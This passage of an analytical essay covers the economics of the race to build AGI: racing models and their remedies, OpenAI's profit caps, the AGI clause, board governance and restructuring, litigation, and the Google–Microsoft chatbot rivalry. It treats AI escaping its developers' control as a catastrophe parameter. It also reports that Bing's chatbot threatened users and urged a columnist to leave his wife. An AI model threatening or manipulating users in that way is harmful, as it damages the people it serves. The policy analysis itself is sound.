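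Tan replies that a rival's acceleration is the default in a race already under way. That may well be right about AI companies in 2026, but even then the danger cancels completely only if the rival is ready to deploy at once. In his model, π rises with time because safety research continues until somebody deploys. If the rival would deploy a year later, holding back allows another year of research, which matters more the worse the disaster would be.

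*D* also fails to cancel when the players differ in carefulness. A player who gives its own AGI a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 80% gains a further 0.1 × 30,000, or $3 trillion, from going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Altman's first emails make the same argument without a dollar figure. The figure is reliable only if the player judges its own carefulness accurately.

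### Making the first player pay, or share

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is liability that only the first player to deploy would face, so that it could not cancel out. That player would have to deposit money in advance and would forfeit it for deploying an AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. This avoids the usual problem with liability for extinction, which is that nobody would be left to collect.

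He calculates that the deposit should be 2*D*, one *D* for each player's loss, or $60 trillion in the example. He concedes that nobody could post that much, and thinks the rule would work best for disasters that people survive. Under the rule he describes, a player loses the deposit for deploying without a certificate, but his formula assumes the player loses it only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 2(1 − π)*D*, or $6 trillion, has the same effect. No company has that much cash either, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments. Both figures count only the two players' losses.

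The second remedy is to share the prize, through what he calls a windfall clause. With an equal split, the first player pays *I* for something it could have had by waiting, so each would rather let the other go first. To make the players wait for as long as they would jointly choose, the second player's share has to be

*S*\* = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*),

which comes to 3,000/6,100, or 49%. It is never more than half, and for any very large disaster it is close to half. The difficulty is enforcement. Tan assumes that the first to build safe AGI will dominate everyone else, and a winner that dominant could refuse to pay.

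He also thinks that a "warning shot", a limited disaster caused by AI, would change little, because it would only raise the players' estimates of *D*. That is true if the disaster doesn't change *q*, but one that frightened both players, and that each knew had frightened the other, could lower *q* a great deal.

### Slowing down and watching the rival

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A firm's speed ranges from 0, a pause, to 1, its maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it exceeds that limit, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about their profits, so any restraint they show is selfish.

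Profit grows at a rate α with a firm's own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − *g*)α, which is more. Fudenberg and Koh compared these two amounts with λ, roughly the rate at which racing brings on a disaster:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. Each would rather have both racing than both pacing, which means deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up.
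- If λ lies between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm does best to pace if its rival responds in kind, and to race if its rival always races.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, two level firms that pace earn about 16% more than two that race. But a leader that slows down temporarily against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, even though neither wants to.

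Danger deters the firms in this model, unlike Tan's players, because only the leading firm can cause a disaster. If the leader pauses, the danger falls at least until its rival catches up, and by then the rival has the same reason to stop. The model seems to fit a race with a clear leader, but it fits less well when several companies are within a few months of each other and any of them could cause a disaster.

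In this model, whether high risk leads to caution also depends on how close the firms are to safety at the start. If capability is already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, the leader keeps racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and sacrifice too much.

Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that can hide their most capable systems until release. A firm can then build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals was dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and use this knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that can respond to each other also use it to detect rivals that abandon pacing.

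### Three laboratories and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race between three laboratories. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning it.

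Slowing down helps because safety knowledge accumulates over time. Let *M* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. (A total hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>, so a 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.) In Gan's calibration, *M* is larger when the laboratories are moving faster. The laboratories slow down until *M* is so small that another month of delay is no longer worthwhile.

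For *N* laboratories under a common rule, that point is *M* = *r*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, the rate at which a reward loses value for each month it is delayed. The prize does not affect this point, because one of the laboratories wins it whatever the speed.

A laboratory deciding for itself reckons differently. By arriving a month earlier it adds *M*/*N* to the hazard that all of them face, and it counts only the threat to its own stake. It gains *r*, and it also gains a better chance of the prize, worth κ(*N* − 1)*w*/*N*. Here κ measures how strongly the odds depend on arriving early, and *w* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Setting the cost equal to the gain and multiplying by *N* gives

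*M* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)*w*.

Gan used *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and *w* = 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A racing laboratory therefore requires 33 times as much added safety to accept a month's delay as the three laboratories would require if they decided together.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
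|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No advantage in the contest from arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research, even though it is chosen only to maximise the laboratories' joint profit and gives no weight to anyone else's life. If the laboratories could bind one another to such a rule, the profit motive alone would make them very cautious.

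The share of the danger that comes from the contest, rather than from the externality (the harm to rivals that each laboratory ignores), depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction achieved under the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the harm behaves as though every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

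These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The contest's importance in the model therefore follows from the speed he assumed. The more interesting finding is that the contest is mild. A year's lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a laboratory's chance of the prize from 33% to 55%, which is far from winner-take-all.

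If developing AI at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share of the reduction falls to 44%. If the chance is 10%, three laboratories would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even if arriving early did not improve their chances of winning the prize. Anyone who thinks the risk is that low can rely less on a winner-take-all prize to explain the speed of development.

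All of this assumes that safety research progresses steadily while the laboratories wait. If it made no progress, a delay would only prolong the danger at each stage, and laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### Restraint, openness and the White House accord

If one of Gan's laboratories adopts the common-rule share of 0.06% by itself, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. A careful company can therefore reduce the risk alone, but it would give up almost all hope of winning the prize, which would be expensive for its shareholders.

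Complete openness works much better in the model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would advance together. Each laboratory's research would also change everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each laboratory would weigh the two as a common rule does. The laboratories would slow to the same 0.06%.

OpenAI's founders praised openness in 2015 but soon retreated from it. Gan's result does not show that they were wrong to do so. In his model, catastrophe comes from AI that escapes its developers' control. In 2016, Sutskever worried instead about unscrupulous people using published research, a risk the model leaves out. Gan also points out that in practice research is published late, that laboratories would keep some of it private, and that foreign rivals would read what they published.

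He applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but stayed free to develop as fast as they liked. In the model, the race continues at the same pace because laboratories still gain as much from going faster. If the audits led every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The laboratories would offset some of the benefit by using all of the remaining 75% for capability research. A common rule with the same share for safety would reduce the risk to 4.1%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the gain.

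This verdict depends a good deal on Gan's simplifying assumption that laboratories choose a single research share for the whole period and cannot respond to one another. A voluntary promise to slow down is bound to fail under those conditions, since breaking it has no consequences. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such a promise because each will start racing if the other breaks it. The accord might help companies keep their promises if it let them see their rivals' progress, but it does not require them to publish their audit results.

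### Do more competitors mean less care?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms in the model grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be disastrous. In Gan's model, which gives a similar result, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four.

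Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that number, a firm expects to gain from achieving it. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt the firms whether they took part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is Tan's reasoning, but here it applies only when there are enough competitors, so a policy that reduced their number could change the remaining firms' incentives.

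The critical number also affects what governments should do about computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it may also make AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work alongside their research. Limits on computing power meant as a precaution could therefore increase the danger in such a market.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about what happens when one firm slows down on its own. They find that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory stands to keep anyway. If it is less, they speed up. Nobody knows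 the real ratio, so we can't tell from these models which way rivals would respond.

Competition can increase care as well as reduce it. Airlines and carmakers compete partly on safety because their customers value it. Trout reviewed the economics of accidents and found that rivalry between similar products can raise spending on safety, sometimes beyond what is worthwhile. A firm that mainly fears bankruptcy after an accident may also take more care than it should, while one that mainly fears bankruptcy from poor sales takes less.

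Those benefits are strongest when the victims are customers. Trout found that when the victims are outsiders, competition can lead firms to take too little care, particularly if safety research is expensive upfront and rivals can copy the results. One study found that firms in concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted this.

Human extinction would kill an AI company's customers along with everyone else, but customers have little reason to pay more for a chatbot from the most careful company. Someone who buys a safer car is less likely to die in a crash, whereas someone who buys that chatbot is as exposed as everyone else to a disaster at the least careful company. Competition may well give AI companies good reasons to prevent bad medical advice or leaks of customers' data, but hardly any to prevent extinction.

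### Racing in the laboratory

Actual people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending in each round. Unsafe choices also increased a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk, for a player who always chose unsafe development, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

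The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of the 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. Those who began with unsafe development also tended to keep choosing it.

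The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When strategies spread strictly according to their payoffs, a maximum risk of 10% favours players who are always unsafe. At 60%, the most successful players start unsafely and then respond to what their opponents do. At 90%, they still respond to their opponents but start safely. A much noisier version of the model fitted the participants' choices better, which suggests that many of them were not following any strategy very closely.

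The players' indifference to a risk of 60% or 90% resembles Tan's cancellation but must have a different cause. A setback in the experiment hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the risk did not cancel out, and a careful player was safer. Players could have slowed down to avoid the danger they were creating, but they paid more attention to what their opponent had just done.

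## OpenAI's limits on profit, 2019–2026

In most models of the race, companies take the prize as given and choose only how hard to compete for it. OpenAI tried to limit what its investors could win. By early 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computers, far more than donors had given. Two of its founders had also admitted to Musk that the prospect of a financial return had swayed their judgement. The founders wanted a company that outside investors would fund but could not control, and whose profits would at some point stop going to those investors.

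OpenAI (2019) described a new partnership, OpenAI LP, as a "capped-profit" company. The board of the original nonprofit controlled it, and most of the staff moved into it. Investors and employees held stakes, but all signed agreements that the partnership's duty to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

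TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes a warning from the for-profit's operating agreement, which advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Unlike donors, however, investors could hope to get back a hundred times what they put in.

### What a cap of 100 can do

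An investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. How large OpenAI would have to grow first depends on the size of the investor's stake. If the $10 million bought one three-hundredth of the company, valuing it at $3 billion, and later share issues did not dilute that stake, the cap would have no effect until OpenAI was worth $300 billion. At $100 billion, the investor would have $333 million and keep it all. At $2 trillion, the investor would have $6.7 billion without the cap; with it, $5.7 billion of that would go to the nonprofit.

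The profit cap matters only if AGI is about as profitable as its believers expect, which is what OpenAI intended. OpenAI wrote that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff, and the cap would send most of the excess to the public.

The cap does much less to discourage anyone from funding a dangerous project. If the investor will get either the capped $1 billion or nothing, he breaks even when the chance of success is 1%. Without the cap, and with a prize of $2 trillion, he would break even at 0.15%. The cap therefore deters only people who think the chance lies between those two figures, and few investors would claim to estimate it that precisely.

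The firm invented earlier, which could spend $100 billion for a 30% chance of $2 trillion, stood to make 20 times its outlay, so a cap of 100 would not touch it. With a cap of *k* times the outlay, its owners' expected gain in billions of dollars is

0.30 × 100*k* − 50 − 100,

which falls to zero at *k* = 5. Only a cap below five would make them refuse. A cap of four, for example, would stop this project but not a perfectly safe one with the same odds of success, which would still be worth 0.30 × 400 − 100 = 20. But it would also turn investors away from any safe project with less than a 25% chance of success. OpenAI, which had to persuade people to hand over billions, could hardly choose a number that low at the start.

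The cap may have come closer to limiting profits later. According to documents that OpenAI gave to investors, the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, totaled about $100 billion. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. If the $100 billion limit applies to all of that money, the average cap was less than eight times the investment. But The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten such rises, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times.

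### Who decides what counts as AGI

OpenAI had a second way of keeping profit out of the most important decisions. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. Microsoft's licences would end once OpenAI's board determined that it had reached AGI. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the purpose was to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use.

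The AGI clause could work only if someone could tell when AGI had arrived. The Charter's test, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, is too loose to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a stricter test in 2023. According to its account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the full $100 billion or so to which the earliest investors were entitled.

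The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the Charter's definition of AGI, not a replacement. If so, a lucrative chatbot that did not also meet the Charter's definition would not qualify, although commentators joked that OpenAI now defined intelligence in dollars. OpenAI had meant to withhold AGI from its investors, but under the profit test it could not do so until it had a system that could earn enough to pay them in full. Microsoft could still have sold a system that could do most human work but had no clear route to $100 billion in profit. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

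The clause also gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early and Microsoft an incentive to deny it for as long as possible, although whether AGI had been achieved should have been a scientific question.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board still had the power to hire and fire the chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of its six members used that power to dismiss Altman. They were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Their stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

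The directors gave no examples. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as interim chief executive that Sunday, said publicly that they had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

By Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. OpenAI's employees then published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

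The employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Altman's departure put the sale in doubt. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that he would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

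On one reading, money overrode oversight. The 2019 structure had preserved the directors' formal authority, since no investor could outvote them and nobody disputed their right to dismiss Altman. But the people who knew how to build the models could leave, and Microsoft could supply them with computers. Microsoft had no cap on its profits and no charter to put ahead of them. If the board had held firm, the same people might have continued the same work under an owner with fewer reasons to stop.

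According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". It could have been if the work had ended with the company, but Microsoft's offer to hire the staff meant that the work would continue. Altman had argued to Musk in 2015 that someone else would build AGI anyway, and the directors now faced a version of that argument in which the other builder was Microsoft.

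The board may also simply have failed to make its case. It asked hundreds of people to accept losing a popular leader, and perhaps a great deal of money, but gave them only one sentence about candour as a reason. Toner later said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, had not told it that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had tried to push her off the board. She added that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of habitual lying and of setting executives against each other.

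The employees saw none of this evidence before they signed. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Both readings can be right, because an employee who was loyal to Altman, distrusted the board and wanted to sell his shares had three reasons to sign the same letter. The episode doesn't show how the staff would have responded to good evidence that a particular model was dangerous, because the board never presented any and seems not to have dismissed Altman on that ground. But the consequences of being wrong had become very serious for everyone involved, so a future board would need a stronger case than the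 law requires, and would need to make it before a rival offered OpenAI's staff jobs.

### The caps come off

In December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was reconsidering the company's structure. Altman told a New York Times conference around then that the founders had not expected to become a product company or to need so much capital, and "would have picked a different structure" if they had. The board's first plan would have turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have had shares and charitable work but no control over the company. After objections from former employees and others, and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

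OpenAI dropped its profit caps. Altman explained in a letter that they had made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did with many companies in the field. This argument is coherent, because a cap mainly guards against one company winning the whole market and its investors owning much of the economy. If several companies share the market, competition will hold profits down and a cap is less useful.

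But a cap costs investors nothing if they never expect to reach it, and OpenAI's investors wanted the old arrangement gone. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in the two most recent rounds had reportedly won the right to reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not remove its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines. They may have disliked the complexity more than the limit. Still, the investor who owned one three-hundredth of a $3 billion company would have reached his cap by 2025, when the restructuring valued OpenAI at about $500 billion.

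OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now hold ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

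Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how large the prize turns out to be. Suppose that all the investors' caps had added up to $500 billion (the real total is not public) and that the nonprofit would have received nothing until they were paid. Leaving the warrant aside, the nonprofit's share in billions of dollars would be:

| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's share with caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
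|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 260 |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 2,600 |

The two arrangements are equal at about $676 billion. The Foundation does better with its shares below that figure, and the investors do better above it. The investors gain most if OpenAI builds something that replaces much of the world's labour, which is the case the caps were meant for. The warrant would return part of the difference to the Foundation, but OpenAI says only that the extra equity would be "significant".

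The Foundation does benefit from having wealth that it can use now. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) emphasised that the nonprofit would have major resources "before AGI arrives", and committed it to spend $25 billion, initially on curing diseases and on technical defences against AI's risks. The nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps would also have become more remote each year if the caps had kept rising by 20% a year.

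The change also affects the motives of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Under the caps, it earned money only if OpenAI was enormously successful, so if it had cared only about money, it should have favoured long shots. Ordinary shares give it a more normal appetite for risk, although the warrant again rewards only a very large success. But holding back a valuable model would now immediately cost the Foundation a lot of money. Each 1% fall in OpenAI's share price takes $1.3 billion from the Foundation's original stake, which its directors could have spent on medicine.

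### The end of the AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract at the same time. Under the new terms (Microsoft, 2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This dealt with the conflict of interest over the definition of AGI, but a declaration would now change much less. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, "with appropriate safety guardrails", and those rights now covered models built after AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway.

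Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. In most models of the race to AGI, adding a competitor makes everyone less careful.

The last financial consequence of reaching AGI ended six months later. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI had originally promised to keep AGI out of the hands of Microsoft, its main investor, but within seven years it had sold Microsoft the right to use it.

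### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a public benefit corporation as a company that "is required to advance its stated mission" and to consider everyone its work affects. The law of Delaware, where OpenAI Group is incorporated, is less demanding. It requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, but does not specify how much weight to give each. A court will accept a decision by well-informed directors with no personal interest in it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it.

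This protects a cautious board more than it restrains a reckless one. If the directors delayed a profitable model because it might be dangerous, shareholders would find it hard to sue them. If they released it, they could say they had weighed the danger against its medical benefits, and a court would probably accept that too.

Hardly anyone can challenge the balance the directors strike. Only stockholders may sue over it, and while a company is private, those suing must together own at least 2% of its shares. In June 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so 2% would cost about $17 billion. The public cannot sue on these grounds, even though the directors are supposed to consider its interests and it would bear nearly all the harm from a catastrophe.

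OpenAI accepted stricter terms in its agreements with the two attorneys general. On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. If these terms hold, they matter more than the company's legal form, because they forbid directors to weigh the profits that would tempt them.

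The Foundation can enforce them because it appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board. When the restructuring closed, the only exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the Group's meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. Apart from these exceptions, the people who would have to dismiss the Group's directors are those directors themselves. They include Altman, who runs the company, and Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who used to work there.

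The attorneys general can also take OpenAI to court. After the restructuring, Rob Bonta of California promised to keep "a close eye" on the company, and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as Not For Private Gain noted. They have real power over a charity's assets, but judging whether a new model is safe enough to release requires different skills, and they would usually have to rely on information from OpenAI.

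### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, tried to enforce its original mission as a donor. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company for breach of charitable trust, and he later added Microsoft, accusing it of helping them. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit and make OpenAI and Microsoft return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyers argued that the founders had drained the nonprofit of staff and intellectual property after 2019 and left it a shell. One of them, Steven Molo, compared it to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit, had attached no conditions to his gifts and was trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023. They also pointed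 to the nonprofit's stake, by then worth around $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. A stake that large weakens the claim that the founders had stripped the nonprofit of its assets.

On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). He had three years to sue, and the jurors found that he had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than that. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult (Fortune, 2026).

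No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's founders broke a promise to the public when they let private investors in. But the case shows why it is awkward to rely on donors to protect a mission. Donors must sue within a few years of a change, though its effects may take much longer to appear, and a donor with the money to sue may also own a rival, as in this case.

### Three dismissals

Directors and attorneys general can enforce a safety rule only if they learn that someone has broken it, and much of that information has to come from staff. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information,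 and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, although talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

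An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets needs rules about who may share them, and safety researchers can break such rules like anyone else. But colleagues who are unsure what the rules allow may say less to outside evaluators, whether or not OpenAI intended that. The three people working on safety could not save their own jobs, although in 2023 more than 700 employees acting together had been able to reverse a board decision within days.

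### A postponed listing

OpenAI's new structure allows it to sell shares to the public, and it filed confidentially to do so in June 2026. Reports emerged later that month that it might wait until 2027. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, attributed the possible delay to Altman's wish for a $1 trillion valuation, about 17% above OpenAI's valuation at the time of filing. Markets were unsettled, and shares in SpaceX, which by then included Musk's AI business, had jumped after listing and then fallen sharply.

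In September Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not list in 2026, and gave a different reason. "Given everything happening with safety", he told Fortune, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, also quotes him defending the company's complicated governance with reasoning close to that of 2019, namely that its mission might call for choices "not obviously in the interest of our business".

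Altman may well have meant it, but the delay is weak evidence that OpenAI can act against its own interests. In June, before he gave safety as the reason, the company already had commercial reasons to wait, and it lost little by waiting as long as private investors kept funding it. Keeping a finished model off the market while a rival sold a similar one would be a much harder test.

A listing would make it easier for stockholders to sue OpenAI's directors over how they balance profit and public benefit. While OpenAI is private, the stockholders who sue must together own about $17 billion of its stock. Once a Delaware public benefit corporation's shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million is enough. Some new stockholders might sue because the directors had taken too little care, and others because they had taken too much. In the second case, the directors would have to rely on their agreements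 with the attorneys general.

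## Google, Microsoft and Meta: spending so as not to fall behind

The leaders of the large listed companies have mostly given commercial reasons for building advanced AI. Google's most pressing reason was to protect its search engine.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's researchers had invented much of the technology behind it, and Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had not made it generally available. CNBC reported in December that executives had told staff Google had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot gave wrong answers. Later that month the New York Times reported that management had declared a "code red". People might start asking chatbots the questions they had been typing into search engines, and search advertising brought in more than half of Google's revenue.

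Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had little to lose by contrast if chatbots made search less profitable, because its search engine, Bing, handled only a few per cent of the world's searches. On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced a chatbot called Bard, Microsoft put an OpenAI model into Bing. It told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market it gained would bring in about $2 billion a year. Nadella told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", referring to Google. On 8 February, journalists noticed a mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement for Bard, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value.

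Microsoft had also hurried. Within days of its release, Bing's chatbot threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations. These failures posed no risk of extinction, but Google had considered a public chatbot too risky for its reputation until a competitor released one, and its own chatbot had not become more reliable in the meantime.

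Two results in economics fit Google's hesitation and its hurry. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new invention than a newcomer would, because the invention partly replaces something the monopolist already sells. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that this can reverse when a newcomer is about to get the invention. The monopolist will pay more to be first because it stands to lose its monopoly profits, which are usually larger than anything the newcomer could earn competing with it.

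Google kept its search business. Alphabet's search revenue was still growing by 12% a year in the third quarter of 2026, when it reached $63.4 billion, according to 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9%*. That could mean the threat was exaggerated, or that Google's response worked.

### Too little or too much

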